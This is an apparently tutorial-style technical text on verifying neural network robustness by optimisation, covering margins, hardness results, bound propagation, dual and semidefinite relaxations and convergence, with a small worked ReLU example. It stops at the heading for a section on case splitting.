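# Verifying neural networks by optimisation: convergence, proof of optimality and stopping early with bounds

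## The verification question as a minimisation problem

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set, or of finding an input in the set for which it does not. Testing covers only the inputs tried, while a proof covers the whole set, even when inputs can vary continuously and there are infinitely many of them.

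Much of the demand for such proofs comes from image classifiers, which can change the label they assign to a picture after an alteration that a person would barely notice. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, observe that a defence tested only by trying to break it carries no guarantee, and that several defences that seemed successful when published were later broken by new kinds of attack.

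Verification can prove a property only if it can be stated formally. Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a dog", and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. But one can state formally that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender, or that a small network assigns the same labels as the large one it replaces. The standard property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change its label. The label need not be correct, so a network that labels a dog as a cat can still be robust for that input.

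### From a label to a margin

A classifier computes a score for each label and assigns the label with the highest score. Verification starts from one input, the nominal input, and allows each of its coordinates to change by up to r, the perturbation radius, in either direction. For a picture, r limits how much the brightness of each pixel may change, and the pixel must also stay within its valid range, say 0 to 1. The property to prove is that every input within these limits, called an allowed input, gets the same label as the nominal input. An allowed input that gets a different label is a counterexample.

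Now define the margin at an input x as

f(x) = (score of the original label) − (highest score among all other labels).

The margin is positive exactly when the network still assigns the original label at x. So the property holds for all allowed inputs exactly when the smallest margin among them is positive. This smallest margin is the true minimum:

f* = min f(x) over all allowed x.

A statement about infinitely many inputs has become a question about the sign of one number.

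The same method works for conditions that don't involve labels. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) builds the margin into the network. It turns a condition of the form "this weighted sum of outputs exceeds b" into an extra output unit with the same weights and a bias of −b. When there are several conditions, the new output is the smallest of their margins if all must hold, as with several rival labels, or the largest if any one is enough. One can also leave the network unchanged, run a separate minimisation for each rival label and require every result to be positive. The verifier α,β-CROWN handles joint conditions in this way, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It also tries to prove that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F may combine a network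 with, for example, the equations of a machine that the network controls.

In what follows, r is always the radius and ε is always the accuracy at which a search may stop. Many papers use ε for the radius, and Bunel and colleagues use it for both, a few pages apart. In VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, a specification file describes the counterexample rather than the property, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The answer "unsatisfiable" therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

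### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network computes its scores from its input by taking weighted sums and passing them through simple non-linear functions. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU unit has two phases, active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative.

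The margin below comes from a network with one input and two ReLU units:

f(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with |x| ≤ r and nominal input x = 0.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | f(x) | x is allowed when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | r ≥ 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | always |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | r ≥ 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | r ≥ 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | r ≥ 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 | r ≥ 1.2 |
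| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.3 | r ≥ 1.5 |

A few values are enough to prove the minimum of f, because f is linear except where a unit changes phase, at x = 0 and x = 0.5, and each linear piece takes its lowest value at an end. A general function could take lower values between the points checked. For x ≤ 0, both units are inactive and f is constant at 0.2. From 0 to 0.5, only ReLU(x) is active, and f = 0.2 + x rises to 0.7. Beyond 0.5, both units are active and f = 1.2 − x decreases.

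If r is at most 1, the falling piece stays at or above 0.2, so f* = 0.2. For larger r, the minimum is at the right-hand edge, x = r, and f* = 1.2 − r. The property therefore holds for radii below 1.2 and fails for radii above it.

At exactly r = 1.2, the minimum is zero, so two labels tie. Authors treat ties differently. Bunel and colleagues count a zero margin as a counterexample, whereas Tjeng and colleagues count an input as an adversarial example only if the original label scores strictly lower than another label. It is safest to call a property violated only when the margin is negative.

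Whether a unit's phase can be predicted depends on the radius r. A unit is stably inactive if its input is never positive, stably active if its input is never negative, and unstable if it can be in either phase. For ReLU(x − 0.5), the input x − 0.5 lies between −r − 0.5 and r − 0.5, so the unit is stably inactive when r ≤ 0.5 and unstable when r > 0.5. ReLU(x) is unstable at every positive radius.

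### Why unstable units make the problem hard

If every unit is stable, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs. Minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints is a linear program, which fast general methods can solve. With unstable units the problem is no longer a linear program, because they can make the margin non-convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. If a point on a convex function is the lowest in its neighbourhood, it is the lowest everywhere. The function f in the example is not convex, because it is 0.2 at x = 0 and x = 1 but 0.7 at x = 0.5.

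Moving downhill in small steps can miss the global minimum. With r = 1.5 and a starting point of x = 0.3, such steps lead left to x = 0, where the margin levels off at 0.2. The true minimum of −0.3 is at x = 1.5, on the far side of a hill. Gradient descent, the method that trains networks, takes steps of this kind and provides no way to tell whether the point where it stops is the global minimum.

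We can always find f* by fixing a phase for every unstable unit, solving the linear program that remains, and repeating this for every combination of phases. The smallest result is f*. The example has four combinations, one of them impossible because x cannot be both below 0 and above 0.5. With 100 unstable units there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Practical methods discard most combinations in groups, but the number left to check may still grow exponentially with the number of unstable units.

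There is probably no method that is fast on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

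Katz and colleagues announced the result for ReLU networks in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a counterexample and ran it through the network. They did not show that a counterexample with a short description must exist, which is needed because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phases of the units. With the phases fixed, the problem is a linear program, and if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a short description.

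The hardness half of the result comes from encoding a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, in the weights. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three statements is true. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact encoding that uses four ReLUs per clause. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Three of the ReLUs add to the output for each statement that is more true than false, and the fourth subtracts the surplus when more than one is true, so a clause contributes 1/3 if the values satisfy it and 0 if they do not. Rounding all inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so intermediate inputs such as 0.6 bring no advantage. With m clauses, the largest possible output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that can be left unsatisfied.

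Let the margin be (m − ½)/3 minus this output. Then f* is −1/6 if some choice satisfies all the clauses, and at least 1/6 if none does. Anyone who could always find the sign of f* quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly too.

It would be convenient if the hardness went away for simpler networks, and people have looked for restrictions that would achieve this. Few help:

- **Few layers.** Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output.
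- **Narrow layers.** Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove NP-completeness for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer. One unit per layer is easy, and for two or three the question is open.
- **Few inputs.** A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n units in each hidden layer splits its input space into regions on which it is linear, and for fixed d and ℓ their number grows no faster than in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d). Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible general method, on the common assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. With ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, there can already be about 1.9 × 10¹³ regions.
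- **Random noise.** If the hard networks depended on delicate coincidences among their weights, a little noise would dissolve them. Soltanalian adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and finds that a fast exact verifier for all such networks would still contradict a standard assumption of complexity theory.

Approximating f* is also hard in general. Bournez and colleagues show that approximating the minimum output to within a certain constant is NP-hard, and Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum to within any factor is NP-hard.

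Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of non-linear units has a fixed limit. Stable units behave linearly, so in effect only the unstable ones count towards that limit. This largely explains why verification can succeed on large networks. In early work, Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, in part because they could show that a large fraction of the units were stable. For one classifier of handwritten digits and a radius of 0.1, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others. NP-completeness concerns the worst possible network, and Soltanalian states explicitly that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

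### Trapping the minimum between two bounds

A verifier usually cannot compute f* directly, so it bounds f* from below and above. The margin at any allowed input is an upper bound, because f* is the smallest such margin. Getting an upper bound takes a single evaluation of the network, and if the margin is negative, that input is a counterexample. Finding an upper bound close to f* may take a search, known as an attack.

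A lower bound is a number proved to be no greater than f*. The proof must cover all the allowed inputs at once, so sampling cannot produce a lower bound, however many inputs it tries. The bound usually comes from a relaxation, which is an easier problem whose minimum is never greater than f*. The gap at any point in the run is the upper bound minus the lower bound, and it narrows when either bound improves.

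A verifier is sound if it never declares a violated property proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Bollig translates ReLU networks into formulas of linear real arithmetic. An algorithm can decide every statement in this logic, so complete verifiers for ReLU networks are possible in principle. Under a time limit, however, a complete verifier resolves only some of its queries, as an incomplete one does, a point Tjeng and colleagues also make.

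### The sign, the value and the radius

People often use "verify the network" to mean any of three computations: deciding the sign of f*, finding f*, or finding the smallest perturbation that breaks the property.

A run can determine the sign of f* long before it finds the value. In the example with r = 1, a lower bound of 0.05 proves the property, so the run can stop there. To find f*, it would have to continue until the lower bound reached 0.2. With r = 1.5, the input x = 1.3 has a margin of −0.1, which disproves the property, so the run can stop without finding the minimum of −0.3 further out. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, turn a minimiser into a decision procedure by starting its upper bound at zero. The search then drops every part of the problem whose lower bound is above zero, and it stops at the first input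 with a negative margin. The interface of α,β-CROWN has separate commands for verifying and minimising.

The time saved by finding only the sign of f* depends on how far f* is from zero. At r = 1.19, f* is 0.01, so only a lower bound within 0.01 of f* can prove the property. Finding the sign then takes nearly as long as finding the value.

The smallest breaking perturbation comes from a different minimisation, in which the margin is a constraint instead of the objective. This problem finds the input closest to the nominal input among all those with f(x) ≤ 0. In the example, that distance is 1.2. It cannot be inferred from f* at smaller radii, since f* is 0.2 at both r = 0.1 and r = 1. The two quantities also have different units. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes f* ten times larger but changes no labels, so the breaking radius stays the same.

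One can still find the radius by repeatedly deciding the sign of f*, and Tjeng and colleagues mention binary search for this. Suppose the breaking radius lies between 0 and 2. The property holds at r = 1, fails at 1.5 and 1.25, and holds at 1.125 and 1.1875. These five decisions narrow the breaking radius to between 1.1875 and 1.25, and each further decision halves the interval. The largest radius at which the property has been proved, here 1.1875, is a certified radius. Later decisions tend to take more computation because f* is closer to zero. At r = 1.1875, for example, it is 0.0125.

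### How a run can end

The two bounds at the moment of stopping determine what one may report.

| Outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | lower bound > 0 | r = 1, bounds 0.05 and 0.2 |
| Violated | upper bound < 0 | r = 1.5, bounds −0.9 and −0.1 |
| ε-optimal | upper bound − lower bound ≤ ε | r = 1, ε = 0.01, bounds 0.195 and 0.2 |
| Unknown | lower bound ≤ 0 ≤ upper bound | r = 1, bounds −0.1 and 0.2 |

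The label "ε-optimal" describes the value of f*, while the other three concern its sign, so a run can receive two labels at once. The bounds 0.195 and 0.2, for example, also prove the property. But at r = 1.195, where f* is 0.005, a run might stop with bounds of −0.003 and 0.005, which locate f* to within 0.01 but don't settle whether the property holds. If f* is exactly zero, the lower bound can never be positive, nor the upper bound negative, so the verdict stays "unknown" however long the run continues.

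A "proved" verdict needs much more evidence than a "violated" one. A counterexample is a single input that anyone can run through the network. Deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-complete, as Bournez and colleagues show even for their four-unit networks, and no known form of evidence is always short for problems of that class. The rules of VNN-COMP reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, and the organisers recompute the network's output from the input alone. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, while a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores zero. The competition defines an instance as a property, a network and a time limit together, so an "unknown" always depends on the time allowed.

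## Computing a first pair of bounds

A typical run of α,β-CROWN, as Li and colleagues describe it, starts with the steps that need the least computation. The verifier first searches for a counterexample. If this fails, it computes one lower bound on f* over the whole allowed set, and it splits the problem into cases only if the sign of f* is still unknown. The failed search also gives an upper bound on f*, so these two steps produce a first pair of bounds.

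### Upper bounds from gradient attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). From a starting input, it computes the gradient of the margin and takes a step in the opposite direction. It then projects the result back into the permitted region by moving each coordinate that is out of range to the nearest end of its range. In the example with r = 1.5, the slope of f is −1 to the right of 0.5, so steps of length 0.2 lead from x = 0.9 to 1.1 and then to 1.3. The margin there is −0.1, so the search has found a counterexample and can stop.

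From x = 0.3, PGD stalls at a margin of 0.2, as plain gradient descent does. From a negative x, it never moves because the gradient of f is zero there. Only starting points above 0.5 lead to the counterexample, and they make up a third of the allowed inputs. Verifiers therefore run PGD from a large batch of starting points in parallel. With ten random starts, the chance that all of them miss the counterexample is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. The odds may be much worse for an image with thousands of pixels, where the useful starting points may make up only a tiny part of the allowed set.

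Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much PGD misses on small classifiers of handwritten digits. They compared it with an exact solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. For one network and a radius of 0.2, PGD showed that 33.85% of the test images were misclassified or could be made so. The exact solver finished on every image and found that the share was 36.33%, so PGD had missed roughly one vulnerable image in fifteen.

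A search that stalls still gives a valid upper bound if the bound is computed by running the network itself on an allowed input. The input can come from any source, for example a random guess or a nonlinear solver that treats each ReLU as two non-negative quantities whose product is zero.

### Interval arithmetic

The easiest way to get a lower bound is interval arithmetic, which goes forward through the network and computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. With r = 1, x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The input of the other unit, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 + 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.8.

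That bound is valid but far below the true minimum of 0.2, because the calculation combines two values that no single input can produce: ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5, which requires x = 1.

Tighter methods still need these ranges. The input to each unit has a range [l, u], where l and u are called intermediate bounds or pre-activation bounds. They determine which units count as unstable, and any slack in them carries over to everything computed from them. Since every unit needs a range, finding the ranges can take longer than bounding the margin. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues explain in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) that verifiers therefore tend to use fast methods for the ranges and save slower ones for the output. If two fast methods give different ranges for a unit, both are valid, and so is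 their overlap.

### The triangle relaxation

A stable unit is linear on its range and needs no relaxing. For an unstable unit with input t and output y, the graph of y = ReLU(t) is a line with a bend in it. The triangle relaxation replaces this bent line with the smallest convex set that contains it, which three inequalities describe:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Some papers call this triangle the Planet relaxation. Replacing every unstable unit with its triangle makes minimising the margin a linear program.

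In the example, let y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). At r = 1, the upper line for y₂ is y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4. The linear program reaches its minimum of −0.3 at x = 0, with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.25. The real network cannot produce these values, because its second unit outputs 0 at x = 0. Running the network at x = 0 still gives a valid upper bound of 0.2, and De Palma and colleagues describe a verifier that gets all its upper bounds this way. Mistaking −0.3 for an upper bound would lead to reporting a violation that does not exist.

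The tightness of the ranges greatly affects the bound. If a method that used less compute had put the second unit's input between −1.5 and 1 instead of between −1.5 and 0.5, the unit's upper line would be higher, and the minimum of the linear program would drop from −0.3 to −0.6.

### Weak duality

Adding up the linear program's constraints with suitable weights, called multipliers, gives a valid bound without solving the program. In the example, r can be any number ≥ 0.5 and λ any number between 0 and 1.

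1. Multiply y₁ ≥ x by λ and y₁ ≥ 0 by 1 − λ, and add the two. This gives y₁ ≥ λx.
2. For the second unit, l = −r − 0.5 and u = r − 0.5, so its upper line gives 2y₂ ≤ s(x + r), where s = 1 − 0.5/r. Since sr = r − 0.5, this is the same as 2y₂ ≤ sx + r − 0.5.
3. Insert both into f = 0.2 + y₁ − 2y₂. The result is f(x) ≥ 0.7 − r + (λ − s)x.
4. The right-hand side is linear in x, so its lowest value over |x| ≤ r is at one of the ends: f(x) ≥ 0.7 − r − r·|λ − s|.

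At r = 0.6, s is 1/6, and λ = 0.1 gives f ≥ 0.06. This proves the property, although the best choice, λ = s, would give 0.1. By weak duality, every admissible multiplier gives a lower bound on the minimum of the relaxation, which is no greater than f*. The bound is therefore valid whether λ is a guess or the output of an interrupted optimiser, and a bad choice only makes it lower. With λ = 0, the formula gives the interval bound, 1.2 − 2r.

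With λ = s, the formula gives 0.7 − r, which is the minimum of the relaxation (−0.3 at r = 1). More generally, Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best multipliers attain the minimum of any relaxation that treats each layer separately.

### Linear bound propagation

The lower bound in y₁ ≥ λx is a line through the origin with slope λ that lies below the graph of the ReLU. Linear bound propagation bounds every unstable unit from below by one such line and from above by the triangle's upper line, then works backwards from the output.

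The method begins with the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative, so that the new sum is never greater than the margin. It then writes the inputs of those units as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs are left. The result is one linear function that lies below the margin on the whole allowed set. This function is easy to minimise over a box, because each input takes the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative.

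The four steps above apply this procedure to a network with one hidden layer. In the third step, λx and sx partly cancel, which is possible because both refer to the same x. Interval arithmetic doesn't allow this cancellation. Li and colleagues point out that the extra computation is small, since a backward pass of this kind takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The methods in this family differ mainly in how they choose the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin gives it the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l). CROWN picks a slope for each unit by a fixed rule. In α-CROWN the slopes, written α, are variables that gradient ascent improves for the query at hand. The example shows why that is worth the trouble:

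| Slope λ for ReLU(x) | Lower bound at r = 0.6 | Lower bound at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 (Fast-Lin) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| best | 0.1 (λ = 1/6) | −0.3 (λ = 0.5) |

Fast-Lin's slope for this unit is 0.5 at every radius. This slope is the best possible at r = 1, but at r = 0.6 it fails to prove a property that λ = 0.1 proves.

### Dual solvers

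Linear bound propagation amounts to evaluating a dual problem at one choice of multipliers, usually not the best one. A dual solver starts from such a choice and improves it step by step.

De Palma and colleagues use Lagrangian decomposition. They cut the network between the weighted sums and the ReLUs, so that every number at a cut has two copies, one computed by the weighted sum and one used by the ReLU. The copies should be equal, but the method drops this constraint and instead adds each difference, times a multiplier, to the objective. For fixed multipliers, the pieces can be minimised separately, and each minimum is easy to find. For an unstable ReLU, it is enough to try the three corners of its triangle.

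In the example with r = 1, the cut numbers are the inputs of the two units. Call their prices p₁ and p₂, where each price multiplies the ReLU's copy minus the computed copy. If both prices are zero, the copies can differ at no cost, and the bound is −0.8, as in interval arithmetic. Now let p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = 0.5. Then:

- the piece with x contributes 0.5x − 0.5(x − 0.5), which is 0.25 for every x;
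- the first unit contributes the smallest value of y₁ − 0.5t at its corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is 0;
- the second contributes the smallest value of −2y₂ + 0.5t at (−1.5, 0), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which is −0.75.

Together with the constant 0.2, this makes −0.3, the minimum of the triangle relaxation. Any other prices would also have given a valid bound.

Stopping early is safe only because the solver works on the multipliers. If a solver that works on the original variables of the linear program stops early, the value it has reached may not be a lower bound. For example, at r = 1, the point x = 0.5, y₁ = 0.5, y₂ = 0 satisfies every constraint of the relaxation, but its value is 0.7, which is far above f*.

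The other advantage is speed. Solving the pieces requires only the operations of ordinary forward and backward passes, and De Palma and colleagues report solving several hundred linear programs at once on a single GPU.

### How the multipliers converge

The solver improves the Lagrange multipliers by changing each one in proportion to the current difference between the two copies of its variable. This difference is a supergradient. For a concave function (a convex function turned upside down), a supergradient at a point is the slope of a straight line that touches the graph there and is nowhere below it. Where the function is smooth, the supergradient is the ordinary gradient.

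Dual functions have kinks, however, and the best point often lies on one. At r = 1, the bound as a function of λ is −0.3 − |λ − 0.5|, a tent with its peak at 0.5. The supergradient is 1 on the left of the peak and −1 on the right. It never shrinks as λ gets close, so the user has to make the steps shrink:

| Step sizes, starting from λ = 0 | Successive bounds |
|---|---|
| constant, 0.3 | −0.8, −0.5, −0.4, −0.5, −0.4, … |
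| 0.4, 0.4/2, 0.4/3, 0.4/4, … | −0.8, −0.4, −0.4, −0.33, −0.37, −0.31, … |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, … | −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.45, … towards −0.4 |

With constant steps, λ jumps back and forth across the peak for ever. In the second row the steps tend to zero but their sum grows without limit, and these two conditions guarantee convergence to −0.3. In the last row the steps add up to only 0.4, so λ never reaches 0.5, and the bound settles at −0.4 as if it had converged. A bound that has stopped moving is therefore weak evidence that the multipliers are the best ones.

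In the second row the bound also gets worse at one point, from −0.33 to −0.37. Such drops are normal, and keeping the highest bound found so far guards against them. This takes almost no extra computation, because the solver already has to compute the minimum of every piece to get the supergradient. The algorithm that De Palma and colleagues print returns the bound at the last iterate, so anyone who stops such a solver at an arbitrary moment should add a line that stores the best value.

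Supergradient methods can also be slow. In the worst case, cutting the remaining error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many steps. De Palma and colleagues therefore offer a second solver, a proximal one, which adds a quadratic penalty on the differences between copies. The penalised problem is smooth, and a formula gives the best step length for each layer. The user must still choose one setting, η, and a larger η makes the changes in the Lagrange multipliers smaller. The solver minimises the penalised problem only approximately, so the value it reaches is not a guaranteed bound. It therefore finishes by computing the original, unpenalised bound at the final multipliers.

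### Concave and non-concave problems

With suitable step sizes, a dual solver that runs for long enough approaches the best bound its relaxation allows, because the dual bound is a concave function of the multipliers. For any fixed x and unit outputs, the margin plus the weighted constraints is linear in the multipliers. The dual bound is the minimum of these linear functions, and such a minimum is always concave, even if the original problem is not convex. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so the solver cannot get stuck at a worse one.

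The lower bound is not in general a concave function of α-CROWN's slopes, because slopes in successive layers multiply one another. For example, consider the function ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.5) with |x| ≤ 1, where the inner unit has a lower line of slope a and the outer unit has one of slope b. Propagation gives the lower bound −b(a + 0.5), which is 0 at a = 1, b = 0 and −0.5 at a = 0, b = 1. At the midpoint, a = b = 0.5, the bound is −0.5, but a concave function would be at least −0.25 there. Gradient ascent on such a function is not guaranteed in general to find the best slopes.

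Every iterate still gives a valid lower bound, because a line with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below its ReLU whatever the other slopes are. PGD minimises a non-convex function and may end in a poor local minimum, but it still gives a valid upper bound on the minimum margin, because the margin it finds is that of an actual input.

### Relaxation error and unfinished convergence

The distance from f* down to the current lower bound has two parts. One is the relaxation error, from f* to the minimum of the relaxation. The other is unfinished convergence, from that minimum to the bound that the current multipliers give. In the example with r = 1 and λ = 0:

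| Quantity | Value | Distance to the next |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum f* | 0.2 | 0.5 (relaxation error) |
| Minimum of the triangle relaxation | −0.3 | 0.5 (unfinished convergence) |
| Current lower bound | −0.8 | |

Further iterations can recover at most half of the distance. The best bound they can reach is −0.3, which does not settle whether the property holds. The property does hold for every radius below 1.2, but no λ can prove it for radii of 0.7 or more.

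In a real run f* is unknown, so the split can't be seen directly, but it is often possible to tell when further iteration is pointless. Any point that satisfies the relaxation's constraints has a value at least as high as the relaxation's minimum. The point x = 0, y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0.25 has the value −0.3, so no multipliers can raise the bound above −0.3. A verifier that finds a feasible point of the relaxation with a value of zero or less can stop iterating on that relaxation and switch to a tighter one or to splitting.

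Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compare the effects of incomplete convergence and of the relaxation itself. They solved the triangle relaxation exactly, with a separate linear program for each end of every hidden unit's range, and compared the results with those of a fast propagation method. On a PGD-trained network with two hidden layers of 100 units, at a radius of 0.1, fast propagation left 71.34% of the test images misclassified or unverified. Solving the relaxation exactly reduced this to 61.59%. The MILP solver, with an hour per problem, reduced it to 34.37% and found actual errors or counterexamples for 16.25%. Full convergence, including for the hidden units' ranges, therefore gained about 10 percentage points, while the relaxation lost at least 27.

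They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that relaxes each layer's non-linearity separately, whether on the original variables or on multipliers. Salman and colleagues prove that taking the dual of the exact, non-convex problem gives the same best bound. The barrier mattered much less for a network trained with such a relaxation in mind, where the exact relaxation gave 17.24% against a true figure of 14.45%, again at a radius of 0.1.

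### Relaxations beyond the triangle

The triangle relaxation uses only the range of a single ReLU's input. A tighter relaxation also includes the weighted sum that produces that input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) reports that a fast propagation method built on this single-neuron relaxation can outperform even the best method that the barrier allows.

The tighter relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities, roughly one for each subset of a unit's incoming weights. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) use weak duality to avoid handling them all. They set nearly all the multipliers to zero, which is always admissible, and work with a small active set. After a fixed number of steps, they add the multipliers of the most violated inequalities, which they can find in linear time, then continue. Waiting for convergence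 before each addition would have no theoretical benefit, because even with the best multipliers for the current set, the point at which they look for violated inequalities need not be an optimal solution of the corresponding linear program. On their networks, this method gave better bounds than standard solvers in about a tenth of the time.

With a single input, as in the example, a weighted sum adds nothing, so this relaxation is the same as the triangle relaxation. Relaxing the two units jointly does help. For |x| ≤ 1, the outputs always satisfy y₁ ≥ 2y₂, as the table of values in the worked example shows at its corners. Adding this inequality gives f = 0.2 + y₁ − 2y₂ ≥ 0.2, which eliminates the relaxation error.

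Finding such inequalities for all groups of units is expensive. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore look for them only among a few units, which they select with rules that other verifiers use to decide where to split. In the verifier Marabou, this solved 49% more queries than the unmodified version and cut the run time by 17%, on fully connected networks for handwritten digits. (In their formula for the triangle's upper line, the denominator should be u − l, not u + l.)

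### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations also get past the barrier, by using products. The conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ t and y(y − t) ≤ 0 describe a ReLU exactly, because together they allow only y = 0 or y = t. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two quantities with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. It requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of any matrix of actual products, rather than that each variable equal its product. Because the variables include products of different units' outputs, the relaxation can represent how units vary together.

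It is costly. With n units, the usual interior-point solvers need memory proportional to n⁴ and time proportional to n⁶. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, brought the memory down to a multiple of n by solving the dual with a supergradient method. Their multipliers turn the problem into a single quadratic function, and a dual point is admissible only if a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Restoring this condition after each step would normally be the expensive part. They compute just the smallest eigenvalue and, if it is negative, shift some of the multipliers by that amount, which lowers the bound but makes it valid. (They maximise the violation instead of minimising the margin, so in the paper itself the bounds are upper bounds.)

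The gain was large for networks trained without regard to verification. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, the share of test images proved robust rose from 1% with linear relaxations to 88%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it rose from 6% to 40% at a radius of 2/255.

A dual bound from stopping such a solver early is valid only if the minimum inside it is correct, and that minimum depends on an eigenvalue. Iterative methods approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, so an unfinished estimate makes the bound look better than it is. The final bound therefore needs an estimate that is guaranteed not to exceed the true eigenvalue. Rounding can cause a similar error in all these methods, though usually a much smaller one.

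### When the allowed set is a ball

All the bounds so far assume that each coordinate varies independently. Some specifications instead limit the Euclidean distance from the nominal input, so the allowed set is a ball. Bound propagation encloses this ball in a box when it constructs its lines. With n coordinates, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, they are about 55 times as far.

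Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the slopes that propagation finds and use a semidefinite relaxation to compute a better constant term, valid on the ball itself. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation has about n². In their example, ordinary propagation bounds −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) from below on the disc of radius 1 by −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1, whose minimum on the disc is about −1.71. Their method raises the constant from −1 to about −0.71, which raises the bound's minimum to the function's true minimum, −√2 (about −1.41). For a single layer and a ball centred at zero, they prove that the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n.

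On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 units and a radius of 8/255, α-CROWN proved 2.5% of 200 images robust, and SDP-CROWN proved 63.5%. β-CROWN, which adds case splitting to α-CROWN, proved only 5%. PGD attacks showed that no method could prove more than 72.5%. SDP-CROWN took an average of 73 seconds per image, compared with 47 for α-CROWN.

Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to limit how fast their outputs can change, which favours proofs for balls. Even a crude bound that multiplies one such limit per layer proved 47.5% of the same images, far more than α-CROWN. The ranking of methods also depends on the size of the network. On a small fully connected network for digits, SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% of images at 2.5 seconds per image, while β-CROWN proved 36% at about five minutes per image. A full semidefinite solver proved 53%, one percentage point below the upper bound set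 by PGD, but it took about 20 minutes per image and was too slow for every other network in the comparison.

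## Closing the gap by splitting cases

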